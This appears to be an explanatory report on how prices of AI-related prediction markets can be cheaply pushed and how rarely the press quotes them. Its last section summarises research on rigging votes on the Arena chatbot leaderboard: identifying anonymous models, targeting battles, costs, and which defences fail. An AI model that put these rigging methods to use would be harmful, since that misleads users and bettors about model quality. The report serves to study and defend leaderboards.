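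The main measure is the gap between the average prices in the "yes" and "no" groups. News moves individual markets, but random assignment means that it should affect both groups about equally, so a lasting gap is due to the pushes. The gap started at 10 points and fell to 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days, and 5.6 (plus or minus about 2.6) after 60 days. Traders had therefore undone 25% of the push in a week, 31% in a month and 44% in two months.

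By the 60th day, 46 of the markets had closed. A closed market's price is usually near 0% or 100%, regardless of whether someone moved it two months earlier. The gap was 5.9 points among the markets still open.

In the untouched markets, upward pushes had kept about 4.4 of their 5 points after a week, and downward pushes about 3.1. A difference this large would arise about one time in eight even if direction didn't matter, so it may well be due to chance. If the difference is real, it helps people who want an event to look more likely.

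These are averages over hundreds of markets. Nobody could have seen the effect in a single market, because the remaining 3-point shift was small compared with the price's other movements. The margins of error imply that the price of a market still open after 60 days had typically moved by about 13 points for reasons unrelated to the experiment.

Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market that would have cost more than $2 to move by 5 points, so moving prices about 545 times cost at most about $1,090 in total.

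### Which markets recovered

A typical Manifold market has little trading, which must partly explain why the false prices lasted two months. In the day before the push, people had traded an average of only about 25 cents' worth of Manifold's currency per market, compared with about $870 a day in the Iowa exchange's market on who would win.

Rasooly and Rozzi split the sample in several ways to see where prices recovered faster.

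| Feature of the market | Push undone in a week, markets with more of it | Markets with less of it | Probability of a difference this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 4% |
| Number of traders | 33% | 17% | 6% |
| Number of comments | 31% | 16% | 7% |
| Same question on Metaculus | 47% | 23% | 10% |
| Total trading to date | 31% | 19% | 19% |

All the differences are in the direction the model predicts, but only the first is statistically significant at the 5% level. Only 9% of the markets had a matching question on Metaculus. The features also weren't randomly assigned. A market with many traders may be on a topic where people already agree about the odds, and that agreement, rather than the number of traders, could be what protects it.

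Neglect can't fully explain why the price changes lasted, because about half of the push remained after a week even in markets with recent trading. In the quarter of markets with the most traders (56 on average), people had undone only 37% of it. Manifold also has many automated traders that look for mispriced markets, and they evidently left many of the pushed markets alone.

The Metaculus comparison is weak, but it suggests a second explanation, that traders rely on the market price when they have nothing else to compare it with. Rasooly and Rozzi can't separate the two explanations as cleanly as the Iowa experiment did because they had no twin market. The distinction matters for AI questions because more traffic would correct a neglected price but would do much less to correct one that visitors treat as their best evidence.

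### Play money and dollars

Manifold's users had some reason to correct prices, even though they couldn't turn their winnings back into dollars. They could give their winnings to charity at full value, and they clearly cared about this. In the week after Manifold announced in April 2024 that it would soon cut the donation rate to a tenth, the number of donations to the most popular recipient, a fund run by the charity evaluator GiveWell, rose more than a hundredfold. Manifold's prices were also fairly accurate, in that events priced at around 40% happened about 40% of the time.

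A better test became possible when Manifold opened a set of markets in a second currency, which people could redeem for dollars at about one to one. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment on 110 of these markets between December 2024 and February 2025. They spent $15.72 per trade on average and $175 on the most expensive trade. They moved prices by 4 points instead of 5 because their first paper was already circulating and they worried that a string of identical 5-point jumps would make people suspicious. There were too few markets for a control group, so they could only compare upward pushes with downward ones.

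The gap started at 8 points and narrowed substantially, but it was above zero on every day the researchers measured. Prices for the full sample cover six days because Manifold shut down the dollar markets before the week was over. Prices seemed to recover faster than in the main experiment, perhaps because these markets were busier. Among markets that had traded in the previous day, people undid 43% of the push in the dollar markets and 51% in the play-money ones.

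Redeemable currency made no obvious difference, although 110 markets are too few to rule out a moderate one. The stakes were still tiny. Under the constant-product rule, a trader who fully corrected an average push could expect to make about 60 cents if the market had started at 50% and that was the right price. The experiment shows that paying people in dollars isn't enough to protect a price, but it didn't test markets where traders could make thousands of dollars.

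### Small pushes and absurd ones

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, tried to cause a much bigger price change in a single Manifold market, with consent. He spent about $2 to move the price from 4% to 95%, and other traders reversed the change within an hour.

He spent about as much as Rasooly and Rozzi were willing to spend on a market, but he moved the price by 91 points and they moved it by 5. Yet the effect of their average trade lasted at least two months longer than his. One reason is that larger errors are more profitable to correct. If the right price is 4% and the market is at 95%, a "no" share costs 5 cents and is worth 96, so buying it multiplies your money by 19 on average. Correcting a push from 50% to 55% earns only 11% on average, which may not be enough to justify researching the question.

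Another reason is that people can tell a price of 95% is wrong without doing any research. A price of 55% on whether a company will release a model by June looks plausible, as did the earlier price of 50%. The successful manipulators in Deck's laboratory also left prices that looked unremarkable.

Rasooly and Rozzi expect medium-sized pushes to have the largest lasting effect, but they couldn't test this because every push in their main experiment was the same size. Alexander's test doesn't settle the question either, because it used only one market and had nothing to compare it to. That market also started at 4%, which would have kept it out of Rasooly and Rozzi's larger experiment. They only used markets they could afford to move by 5 points in either direction, which excludes any priced below 5% or above 95%.

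An absurd price that lasts an hour might still be enough for someone who wants a screenshot, but a small price change is more likely to last until a journalist checks.

### Distant questions, large venues and readers

This evidence poorly represents the AI questions people argue about most. Rasooly and Rozzi's main sample had only questions due to resolve by the end of 2025. If more distant questions are easier to manipulate, as they suspect, their results underestimate how easily markets on AI timelines can be manipulated, but their data cannot show whether they are right. The sample also had no markets with fewer than 10 traders. Judging by the splits above, prices in such markets would probably recover even more slowly.

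The thinnest real-money AI contracts have about as many participants as the markets in the experiment. Polymarket's Amazon contract had 23 traders, and the average market in the main experiment had 27. A push on Polymarket could still fade faster, because professional traders may watch it and have more to gain. Rasooly and Rozzi didn't test their design on very high-value markets, noting that it would be expensive and that there are few such markets to randomise over.

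They think their results somewhat understate what a determined manipulator could do. They placed only one bet per market, whereas a manipulator could bet again whenever the price slipped, vary the size of the bets, or post comments arguing for the price they want. Each additional bet costs money, though, and gives other traders another chance to notice.

None of the field experiments measured what people outside the market concluded from the price. A price that stays 3 points too high for two months has no effect on public opinion if nobody reads it, and may not have much if people do. The only evidence on how people respond to manipulated prices comes from the laboratory, and some of it suggests a different harm, that people rely too little on prices. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021), participants played managers who could base a decision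 on a market price. When manipulators were in the market, the managers underused the information in prices. Suspecting manipulation also made them trust the market less and choose worse policies, even when nobody was manipulating it.

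## Trading records: thin AI markets and the prices that reach the news

Rasooly and Rozzi chose which markets' prices to push. Trading records cover the markets that people quote and show how much money was behind a price, but not why anyone traded.

### The order books behind quoted prices

Astral Codex Ten discussed a contract on Anthropic reaching a $500 billion valuation, whose price fell 14 points after the Pentagon's announcement in February 2026 and then partly recovered. About two weeks later, the order book was so thin that a trader could have moved the price from 90% to 75%, about as much as the earlier drop, with $59 counting the offers on one side of the book, or $370 counting both the "yes" and "no" sides. A price that $370 can move by 15 points is weak evidence of how investors took the news, though the book may have been thicker at the time of the announcement, and nobody has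 shown that one person caused the drop.

Astral Codex Ten also cited the price of a synthetic Anthropic share on Ventuals, a small trading platform. The share is a contract with no fixed end date whose price should follow the value of Anthropic's stock until the company goes public. It fell by about 10% on the news and recovered within days, with about $600,000 of trading over the four days. Judging by a later order book, selling about $40,000 worth could have caused a 10% fall. If so, one person could have caused the fall by selling that much on Friday and the recovery by buying it back after the weekend.

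Correcting the fall would have earned a trader little. Suppose a trader had seen at once that the news didn't matter, bought 30% of the shares others were selling, at around $500 each, and sold them at $525. The profit would have been about $1,900, based on a rough estimate of the selling that day.

A wide bid-ask spread causes a different problem, because the displayed price then depends on whether the last trade was made by a hurried buyer or a hurried seller. If the highest offer to buy is 20 cents and the lowest offer to sell is 60, a seller who accepts the first sets the price at 20%, and a buyer who accepts the second sets it at 60%. On February 26, the day before the announcement, Kalshi's price for a supply-chain-risk designation was 37%, while Polymarket's price on nearly the same question was 22%. Kalshi's spread was about 40 cents, and its displayed odds were jumping by more than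 20 points for this reason alone. So the gap between the two prices doesn't show that traders on the two venues disagreed, or that anyone could easily profit by trading on both. On Polymarket, a $1,000 trade would have moved the price by about 20 points.

Traders who defend these markets reply that a snapshot of the order book shows only the cost of moving the price briefly. It includes the offers already posted but not the ones people would make if the price looked wrong. At one point, about $500 would have raised Kalshi's price on people colonising Mars by 2050 to 85%, but keeping it there for more than a few hours might have cost millions. That last figure is a guess, but the traders' general point is sound. However, 85% is an absurd price for a Mars colony, and in the randomised experiments the effects of small pushes to plausible prices lasted for weeks.

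Some displayed prices don't come from trades. On April 30, 2026, Polymarket opened contracts on which companies would reach first place on Arena by the end of the year. Within days, *Will OpenAI have a #1 AI model by December 31, 2026?* on Orrery, a site that displays Polymarket's data, showed xAI up 24.5 points to 50% on $13 of trading and Alibaba down 17 points on none. Somebody might well have quoted xAI's 50%. Such moves don't require manipulation, because the displayed price can be the midpoint between offers to buy and sell. The midpoint changes as people post or withdraw offers, and a new market starts with very few of them. In July, Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December* listed five placeholder contracts, with names like "Company B", at 50% each, although only one company can win.

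Even in a busier market, the price can be ambiguous. In early November 2026, Polymarket's page for *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed three different probabilities that Anthropic would go public at a valuation between $1.50 trillion and $1.75 trillion. The headline figure was 65.5%, the FAQ gave 68%, and a written summary gave 62.8%. A "yes" share cost 68.3 cents, and a "no" share cost 37.3 cents, which is equivalent to an offer of 62.7 cents for "yes". So 68% was the price for someone buying immediately, 65.5% was the midpoint between the buying and selling prices, and 62.8% was close to what a seller would have received, although the summary may have just been out of date. The prices of "yes" shares in all eight outcomes added up to 114%.

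Polymarket told visitors that the $319,365 of trading in this market helped ensure its odds came from "a deep pool of market participants", but only $67,976 of that trading was on the leading outcome.

### Why a good track record doesn't show resistance

Another defence of small markets is that they forecast fairly well. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

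Polymarket publishes its average scores by trading volume. In spring 2026, the average was 0.09 for markets with up to $10,000 of trading, 0.07 for those between $25,000 and $100,000, 0.04 for those between $250,000 and $500,000, and 0.02 for those above $1 million. Bigger markets have better (lower) scores, but 0.09 is still respectable.

A score of 0.09 is less impressive if many of the questions are easy. If an event has a 10% chance and the market price is exactly 10%, the expected score is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. For an event with a 2% chance, a correct price has an expected score of about 0.02. A venue can therefore get excellent (low) scores by listing many long shots. Polymarket's monthly contracts on the best AI model include many long shots, because they cover about ten companies and all but one must lose.

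In an essay for Asterisk (2026), the head of a company that sells AI forecasts compared trading volume with price accuracy in Kalshi and Polymarket markets from January 2024 to early March 2026. Removing categories with no plausible use, such as sports, left 6,797 markets that might inform somebody's decision, of which 5,703 had resolved. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, those with more trading had more accurate prices. In shorter markets, the relationship wasn't statistically significant. The author suggests that the most heavily traded short markets may be on entertaining topics that attract uninformed bettors, or that a few people may account for most of the money.

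This suggests that small short-term markets may not be much worse than large ones, but that the lack of trading does matter in markets on AI milestones years away.

But neither set of results tells us whether a price would survive a deliberate push. If the right price is *p* and someone has pushed it up or down by *d*, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + d².

If a market's price was right beforehand, a 5-point push adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to its score on average. Pushing every small market on Polymarket by 5 points would therefore have raised the average score from 0.09 to about 0.0925. Pushing one in twenty would have raised it by about 0.0001, which is too little to detect in the averages. Even a 15-point push in one market out of twenty would have added only about 0.001.

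The averages also mostly cover markets that nobody had a reason to manipulate, so the record could look the same whether or not those markets could resist manipulation. A price can also be wrong on the day a journalist quotes it and right again by the day someone measures its accuracy. Asterisk checked prices 7, 30 and 90 days before each market settled, so it would have missed a distortion that came and went between those dates.

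### AI markets with millions of dollars of trading

Some AI markets are heavily traded, most of all those on which company or model will lead Arena at the end of the month. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) gives monthly totals for both big venues. Polymarket's total peaked at $36.3 million in December 2025 and was still $22.3 million in June 2026, but it fell to $3.3 million in August and was $4.2 million in October. The November markets on the two venues had drawn about $1.95 million combined by November 24.

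Kalshi's version is much smaller. Its best month was February 2026, with $3.2 million in trading volume, and its October market drew only $96,867. These figures aren't quite comparable with Polymarket's, since DeFi Rate counts every Kalshi contract as $1, even one bought for 5 cents. Traders bet on companies at Polymarket and on individual models at Kalshi, so in October Google won on Polymarket while every model listed on Kalshi lost.

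Asterisk found $25 million in markets about which lab would have the top model, less than DeFi Rate reports for December 2025 alone. Asterisk filtered its sample heavily, which probably explains the gap.

Total volume can make these markets look deeper than they are. The January 2026 market drew $29.0 million, but about half of that was on two companies with no realistic chance of winning. Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January?* shows $7.5 million on the Chinese delivery company Meituan and $7.3 million on the French developer Mistral. Google, which won, drew $1.7 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic drew $2.9 million between them.

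The individual trades suggest why. One company's contract for November 2025 drew $514,000 from 1,302 traders. Struct, a site that displays Polymarket transactions, shows the contract's last trades, all at 99.9 cents for "no" or 0.1 cents for "yes". One trader repeatedly bought 2,000 "no" shares, paying nearly $2,000 each time for a possible profit of $2. Each purchase adds about $2,000 to the contract's volume but no new information about the company's chances.

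A contract's price can be fairly hard to move even if there has been little trading. On July 29, 2026, people had traded only $29,700 on xAI having the best model at the end of the year, but standing offers totaled $35,100 and the spread was 0.2 cents. *Don't just put the chart on the screen*, by whirligigbear, suggests measuring thinness by the average amount of money on offer within 5 cents of the midpoint, sampled every hour for a day. This average is closer than total volume to what a manipulator would have to pay. The essay also warns that volume can include wash trading, where someone trades with themselves to make a market look busy.

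The markets that come closest to measuring AI progress are small. In June 2026, Struct's *Will any AI model reach a Chatbot Arena score of at least* showed that 106 people had traded $14,493 on whether any model would reach an Arena score of 1,600 by the end of the year, with $4,396 in standing offers. People seem to prefer betting on which company will be ahead next month.

| Contract | Date | Traded so far | Source |
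|---|---|---|---|
| Any model reaching an Arena score of 1,600 by the end of 2026 | June 2026 | $14,493 | Struct |
| xAI having the best AI model at the end of 2026 | July 2026 | $29,700 | Orrery |
| The next Claude Mythos model starting on Arena at 1,540 or above | June 2026 | $189,000 | Struct |
| Anthropic's IPO valuation, all eight outcomes | November 2026 | $319,365 | Polymarket |
| Anthropic having the best AI model at the end of June 2026 | June 2026 | $1.9 million | Struct |
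| Best AI model at the end of December 2025, all companies | At close | $36.3 million | DeFi Rate |

A market's depth can also change quickly. In early June 2026, Orrery's *Will Anthropic IPO by October 31, 2026?* showed a price of 43%, with $298 in standing offers, a 73-cent spread and a warning that the price was unreliable. By August 19, the same contract had $23,100 in standing offers and had drawn $25,800 of trading in a day, and its price was 74%. A chart of the whole period would show the chance of an IPO rising from 43% to 74%, but the 43% was little more than the midpoint of the spread in a nearly empty order book.

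In June, the year-end market on the best AI model had drawn $10,000 from 89 traders, according to Polymarket, while the market for the end of June had drawn millions. Both are about who leads Arena and have nearly the same title. A journalist writing about the long-term AI race would naturally choose the smaller, year-end market.

### Which price moves newspapers pick up

Someone who cheaply moves a market's price to change perceptions gains little if nobody repeats the price. Ibrahim and Zaki studied how often news articles repeat market prices, using public records of 173.7 million Polymarket trades from 2024 and 2025.

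They collected 6,990 English-language articles that mentioned a prediction-market venue. With help from a language model, they found 1,582 sentences quoting market odds and traced 918 of them to a specific market, nearly all on Polymarket. Two people then checked 303 of the model's labels by labeling the same text without seeing the model's answers. By the first checker's labels, about 99% of the sentences the model identified as quoting odds did quote them, and about 98% of its matches to a market were correct. The check is less informative about how many quotations the model missed.

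Next they looked for abrupt price moves of at least 5 points that came with unusually one-sided trading, meaning net buying or selling in the top tenth for that market over the previous 30 days. They left out the last 48 hours before a market resolved, when prices move towards 0% or 100% anyway. This search produced the 44,976 price jumps mentioned earlier, spread over 9,590 markets.

To see whether these moves came before press coverage, Ibrahim and Zaki compared weeks with an abrupt move to ordinary weeks in the same market. Among the articles in their collection that seemed to be about a market's question, the share that quoted its odds was about 33% higher after a move. They then randomly shuffled the labels for which weeks had a move, keeping topics and calendar weeks fixed. In 1,000 shuffles, they almost never found a difference that large.

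The direction of the result is more certain than its size. Leaving out articles published on the same day as the move reduces the increase to 27%. Under a different statistical model of citation counts, citations are about two and a half times as frequent in weeks with a move.

Ibrahim and Zaki found that a market's existing prominence, measured by earlier trading, best predicted whether journalists would cite it after a move. They had expected the biggest moves to attract the most coverage. Among 16,236 moves, an increase of one standard deviation in prominence was associated with 84% higher odds of a citation within three days. The same increase in the cost of moving the market was associated with 35% higher odds, and in the size of the move with 17%.

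The main result didn't hold in technology markets, the category relevant to AI. Ibrahim and Zaki looked for patterns in 2024 data and tested them on 2025 data. In technology, the citation rate was 27% higher after a move in 2024 but 9% lower in 2025. The link held in sports, politics, finance and cryptocurrency, although it was very small in cryptocurrency by 2025. One explanation they offer is that technology markets often follow product announcements, which reporters can cover directly without citing odds. So this study gives no good reason to think that a sudden move in an AI market makes newspapers more likely to quote it.

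The study also cannot show that price moves cause coverage, even in the topics where the link held. A court ruling, for example, could both move a price and attract reporters, and the data would look the same if a manipulator had moved the price. About three-quarters of the first citations came on a later day than the move, but that would also happen if traders reacted to events faster than newspapers did. Comparing markets on the same topic in the same week helps to rule out a general burst of news, but not news about one particular contract.

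### The cost of getting a false price quoted

Ibrahim and Zaki didn't have historical order books, so they used completed trades to estimate the cost of moving a price. For each contract, they measured how far the price usually moved per dollar of net buying in periods without abrupt moves. If a price usually rises by 1 point for every $2,000 of net buying, a 5-point rise corresponds to $10,000 in net buying. The median estimated cost was $8,144 in technology, compared with $21,773 across all topics and $110,183 in sports.

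Even the technology figure of $8,144 is far higher than the $59 to $370 for a 15-point move in the Anthropic valuation market. One reason is that the two methods measure different things. When people buy, others often post new offers to sell, so more money goes through the market than was in the order book at the start. The study also left out the thinnest markets. To get a usable estimate, Ibrahim and Zaki required at least 1,000 trades in a contract, and only 43% of the contracts they then tested had a clear relationship between trading and price. The contract on an Arena score of 1,600 had 541 transactions by June 2026, and Polymarket showed 131 for Amazon having the best model at the end of the year. Neither would have qualified, so the technology figure probably overstates the cost of moving a typical small AI market.

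They then combined cost and coverage in a ratio they call epistemic leverage:

median net trading behind a 5-point move ÷ share of abrupt moves followed by a citation within seven days.

In the least prominent fifth of the markets, the median cost of a move was $5,171, and newspapers quoted the market's odds after about 18 of 3,247 moves (0.55%). That is one citation for every 180 moves, or about $933,000 per citation. In the most prominent fifth, a move cost $56,927, but about one in 14 was followed by a citation, which works out to $822,000 per citation.

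| Prominence of the market | Median cost of a 5-point move | Moves followed by a citation within a week | Cost divided by citation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $5,171 | 0.55% | $933,000 |
| Second | $7,824 | 1.02% | $770,000 |
| Third | $16,573 | 1.66% | $997,000 |
| Fourth | $25,947 | 3.88% | $669,000 |
| Highest fifth | $56,927 | 6.93% | $822,000 |

The ratio of cost to coverage stays between about $0.7 million and $1.0 million because the two rise together. Obscure markets are cheap to move, but newspapers rarely quote them. Ibrahim and Zaki conclude that the few prominent contracts are more worrying than the thousands of small ones, because a political campaign, an industry group or a government can afford to spend a million dollars.

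The ratio varies much more by topic. It is $455,000 in politics and $5.58 million in sports. In technology it is $1.20 million, because only 0.68% of moves were followed by a citation, at most about 25 citations in two years. On this measure, buying newspaper coverage through a technology market costs more than twice as much as through a political one, even though moving the technology market's price costs less.

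These figures are not the price of an article, though.

 

Ibrahim and Zaki note that most of the money is tied up rather than lost, so the trader can use it again. If the trader lost 5% of the money involved in each push, about the rate in the earlier 106-unit example, 180 pushes in the least prominent markets would cost roughly $47,000.

The citation rates are averages over all abrupt moves, including those in markets that no reporter was following. A manipulator could get more coverage than the average by waiting until a contract's subject was in the news, or by sending the new odds to a journalist. But many of the moves in these averages probably came with real news, and an artificial move without any might attract less coverage.

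The ratio counts any citation within seven days, but a manipulator benefits only if the price is still wrong when the journalist looks. The field experiments suggest that a false price is much more likely to last until then in a market like Manifold's than in one like the Iowa exchange's.

Ibrahim and Zaki also left contracts with more than 50,000 trades out of their cost estimates, so that a few very active ones wouldn't dominate. Their "most prominent" group therefore excludes the largest markets, which are presumably the ones newspapers quote most.

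Finally, nearly all the data come from before the news deals described earlier. Only the CNN and CNBC deals fall within the period, and both date from its last month. If a television ticker or a data feed doubled the citation rate and costs stayed the same, the ratio would halve.

### Where people quote small AI markets

News articles are a poor guide to how AI market prices spread, because people often quote small AI markets in newsletters and social media posts. Ibrahim and Zaki searched a database of online news, which misses most of these. The Anthropic valuation price reached readers through a newsletter. Another newsletter item, The Deep View's *Prediction markets* from December 2025, reported a 74% chance that Google would have the best AI model at the end of March and a 65% chance that it would at the end of June. Anthropic won both markets. That doesn't mean the prices were wrong,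 since an event with a 74% chance fails to happen about one time in four.

The venues also publicize their own prices. On October 10, 2026, Polymarket posted on X that there was a 40% chance of Anthropic pausing AI training by the end of the month. The finance site 24/7 Wall St. covered the post the same day in *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). The site told investors that the figure was too high to ignore because prediction markets combine the bets of people with real money at risk. It didn't say how much money, so readers couldn't tell whether the 40% came from $500 of trading or $5 million.

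Three days later, the Taiwanese reporter 吳 (2026), in *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*, reported market odds of 70% that Google would have October's best model, again without saying how much had been traded. The article treated the odds as a judgment of the companies' technical strength, although the contract pays out based on Arena rank. This market was one of the larger ones, with $4.2 million traded by the end of the month, and Google did win.

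Some reports do include enough to make a reader cautious about market prices. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (August 2026) covered a Kalshi market on which company would lead LiveBench, a benchmark with a coding ranking, at the end of the year. Traders were offering nearly 60 cents for Anthropic, while the median estimate of an eight-member panel was 35%. The gap of about 25 points could mean the price was too high or the panel was too pessimistic about Anthropic. The article also mentioned that nobody was offering to buy the DeepSeek, Alibaba or Baidu contracts, and that all nine contracts would pay nothing if an unlisted company won.

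Software now writes some market commentary. In August 2026, Orrery's *The market moved*, a card designed for sharing online, gave a 62% chance of an Anthropic IPO in October. The contract had drawn $117 of trading, and its price had changed by 0.0 points in a day. The card still included an explanation for a price move: "directional traders may be reading new information".

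## Simulated vote rigging on crowd leaderboards

Voting on Arena is free, whereas moving a market price means risking money. A manipulator's main question is therefore how many votes it takes to move a score. Researchers have estimated this by adding rigged votes to copies of Arena's past voting records. These simulations test how rigged votes affect the scores, but not whether the site can keep them out.

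### How many votes a point costs

Arena computes its scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking things from comparisons between pairs. It fits all the scores together, choosing the set that makes the recorded votes most likely. By the formula given earlier, a model with a 10-point lead over another should beat it about 51.4% of the time.

Suppose a model has 5,000 votes, half of them wins, and all its rivals have the same score. Its wins and losses are equal, so it has that score too. To gain 10 points, it needs 10^(10/400), or about 1.059, wins for every loss. With 2,500 losses that means 2,648 wins, so somebody has to add 148. In general, gaining d points takes

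wins so far × (10^(d/400) − 1)

forced wins. Models with few votes are therefore much easier to move. The table applies the formula to some of the top models in Arena's standings for November 9 to 15, 2026, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported them in *AI大模型周榜* (November 2026). It assumes that each model had won half its votes.

| Model | Votes | Forced wins needed to gain 10 points |
|---|---|---|
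| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4,273 | 127 |
| Muse Wonder | 12,696 | 376 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20,779 | 616 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 45,469 | 1,347 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84,375 | 2,500 |

On Arena's table of November 22, ten more points would have lifted the eleventh-placed model to fifth. A week earlier, Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by 4 points. By the same formula, either 242 forced wins for Argon or 50 forced losses for Carbon would have erased that lead. Carbon's score was easier to move because the model was new and had few votes. In early September, IT之家 reported a 2-point gap between first and second place.

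The formula is only a rough guide. Leading models win more than half their votes, so they need more forced wins. (A model that had won 3,000 of its 5,000 votes would need 178 instead of 148.) Rivals don't all have the same score, and the ones that lose the rigged votes drop a little. Arena also adjusts its fit for answer style and for how often it shows each model. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it has also corrected since May for two biases in votes from ordinary chats. Users favored the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the same company's model had answered earlier in the conversation.

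Honest votes dilute rigged ones, so the effect of rigging fades even if nobody reverses the rigged votes. If the model in the example collects another 5,000 honest votes, half of them wins, its 10-point gain shrinks to about 5. Claude Fable 5 gained about 18,000 votes in the ten weeks to mid-November, so at that rate this would take almost three weeks. That is much slower than the recovery in the Iowa exchange's election market, but a bettor only needs the score to be wrong when the contract resolves.

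### Waiting for the right battle

A manipulator can't simply vote for a chosen model, because Arena picks the two models in each comparison and hides their names until the user has voted. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested this anonymity in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* and could tell whether an answer came from a particular model with more than 95% accuracy.

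They then simulated an attacker who votes for the chosen model whenever it seems to appear and otherwise abstains. The simulation used about 1.7 million real votes and assumed the attacker misidentifies 5% of the answers.

| Change in rank | Rigged votes | Battles the attacker had to start |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

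The headline figure of roughly a thousand votes refers to the middle column. But with 129 models paired at random, any one model appears in about one battle in 65, so the attacker has to start about 65 battles for every rigged vote. Someone promoting a new model might need fewer, because under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site may show new and leading models more often than others.

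By January 2025, Arena had over 190 models, so a given model would appear in only about 1% of battles. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) realized that an attacker could also use votes in the other 99% to improve that model's ranking.

This works because Arena calculates all the models' scores together. Suppose model A is just behind model B. If B loses a vote to a third model, C, B's score falls and A may pass it, even though A wasn't in that matchup. Less directly, the vote also raises C's score, so A's past wins against C count as wins over a higher-rated model and A's score rises slightly.

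Min and colleagues simulated adding 20,000 rigged votes to about 1.7 million past votes. Voting only in battles that included the chosen model raised it by about 4 places on average, and voting in every battle raised it by about 10. When the chosen model never appeared in the new battles, it still gained 5 or 6 places. Adding 100,000 votes from ordinary users barely reduced the gains.

Min and colleagues write that rigging hundreds of votes can improve a model's rank, but the gains they report for 20,000 votes average about one place per 2,000 votes. A few hundred may be enough to pass a rival that is only just ahead. The models they promoted were mostly small or old. In several tests the chosen model started in 92nd place, where few people would notice a rise.

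Another, more realistic simulation used 25 models and about 23,000 past votes, and the attacker had to guess which models had answered. An attacker with the full voting history raised the target model 5 places on average, and one who could see only the public scores raised it 3.

The two studies give different figures for the votes an attack needs, mostly because they count differently. Huang, Nasr and colleagues count only votes in battles where the attacker thinks the chosen model has appeared, while Min and colleagues count every battle. Counted by battles, the first study's attack needed 24,000 to raise the last-place model by 4 places, and the second study's attack got about the same gain from 20,000 when the attacker voted only in the chosen model's battles.

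### Defences and the live site

Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack as

accounts × price per account + actions × price per action + cost of learning to recognize the model.

If a site has no defences, one account is enough and each action costs almost nothing. That leaves only the last term, estimated at $440. Arena did have defences, so nobody could have bought a higher rank there for that amount.

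Each defence raises one of the other terms. Requiring a login makes accounts more expensive, and limiting each account's activity means the attacker needs more accounts. With a limit of 100 battles per account, the 206,000 battles in the table would take 2,060 accounts. Arena could also refuse to count prompts that someone has already used, which would cost the attacker an estimated $2.20 per action. If every battle needed a new prompt, moving from second place to first would cost about $99,000, and moving from fifth to first about $453,000.

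These figures assume that an outsider is rigging the votes. A developer can recognize its own model's answers much more easily, so a rule about new prompts may do little to stop it.

The researchers told Arena about the problem in August 2024 and worked with its developers on defences. Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and a system for detecting malicious users. It was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs. However, people may ask different questions if they have to log in and are no longer anonymous.

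Huang, Nasr and colleagues also tested a way to catch suspicious voters by comparing each person's votes with the normal pattern. It caught attackers who voted at random when their model was absent, but not those who behaved more like ordinary users. Adding random noise to the published scores made the careful attackers easier to catch, but it also made the public ranking less accurate.

Min and colleagues had similarly mixed results. Suspending users who kept giving the same response removed 80% of the gain from the simplest attack, but didn't work against more varied voting. They also tried discarding improbable votes, such as a win for a model that should win less than 30% of the time, but the best attacks still moved a model up 6 or 7 places.

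That filter would be even less useful at the top of the leaderboard. A model has to trail by about 147 points before its chance of winning falls below 30%, and only 26 points separated first place from tenth on November 22. The filter would therefore keep every vote between two of the top ten models, including the rigged ones. It would also discard honest votes for the weaker model in lopsided pairs, which would make the stronger one look better than it is.

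None of these researchers tried to change the real leaderboard. In a simulation, every rigged vote counts unless the researchers have added a filter. On the live site, a rigged vote has to get past the login, bot checks, limits and any defenses Arena hasn't announced. We can therefore use the results to estimate how much damage a given number of accepted votes would do, but not how many Arena would accept.

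In January 2025, Arena said it didn't know of any attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. This is only modestly reassuring because a successful attempt might go unnoticed, and one bettor has since said he rigged votes there (a later section covers his account).

### Close races

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how many existing votes you would have to delete to change the leader. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes and recalculated the scores.

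Deleting two votes from a set of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to change the top-ranked model from one version of OpenAI's GPT-4 to another, which had been just behind it. Both deleted votes were losses by the runner-up to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have an unusually large effect because the Bradley-Terry model assigns them a very low probability.

This result is less serious than it sounds, because the researchers deliberately picked the two most damaging votes. Deleting two at random would almost never change the ranking. The two versions must also have been nearly tied, so their order hardly matters except to someone who has bet on it.

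Other rankings were fragile too. Deleting 28 of 29,845 votes was enough to change the leader on Arena's table for questions about images, and deleting 61 of 24,469 was enough on its table for web search. In ratings of basketball teams calculated from 109,892 NBA games, it took 17 deletions, a smaller share of the data than for either Arena table. This does not suggest that the NBA results were rigged, because rankings of close competitors are fragile in general.

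Of the rankings Huang, Shen and colleagues tested, the hardest to change was MT-bench, an older test with 80 carefully written questions. They had to delete 92 of the 3,355 votes by expert judges to change it. They think the better questions and judges may explain this, but MT-bench also compared only six models, which may have been further apart in performance.

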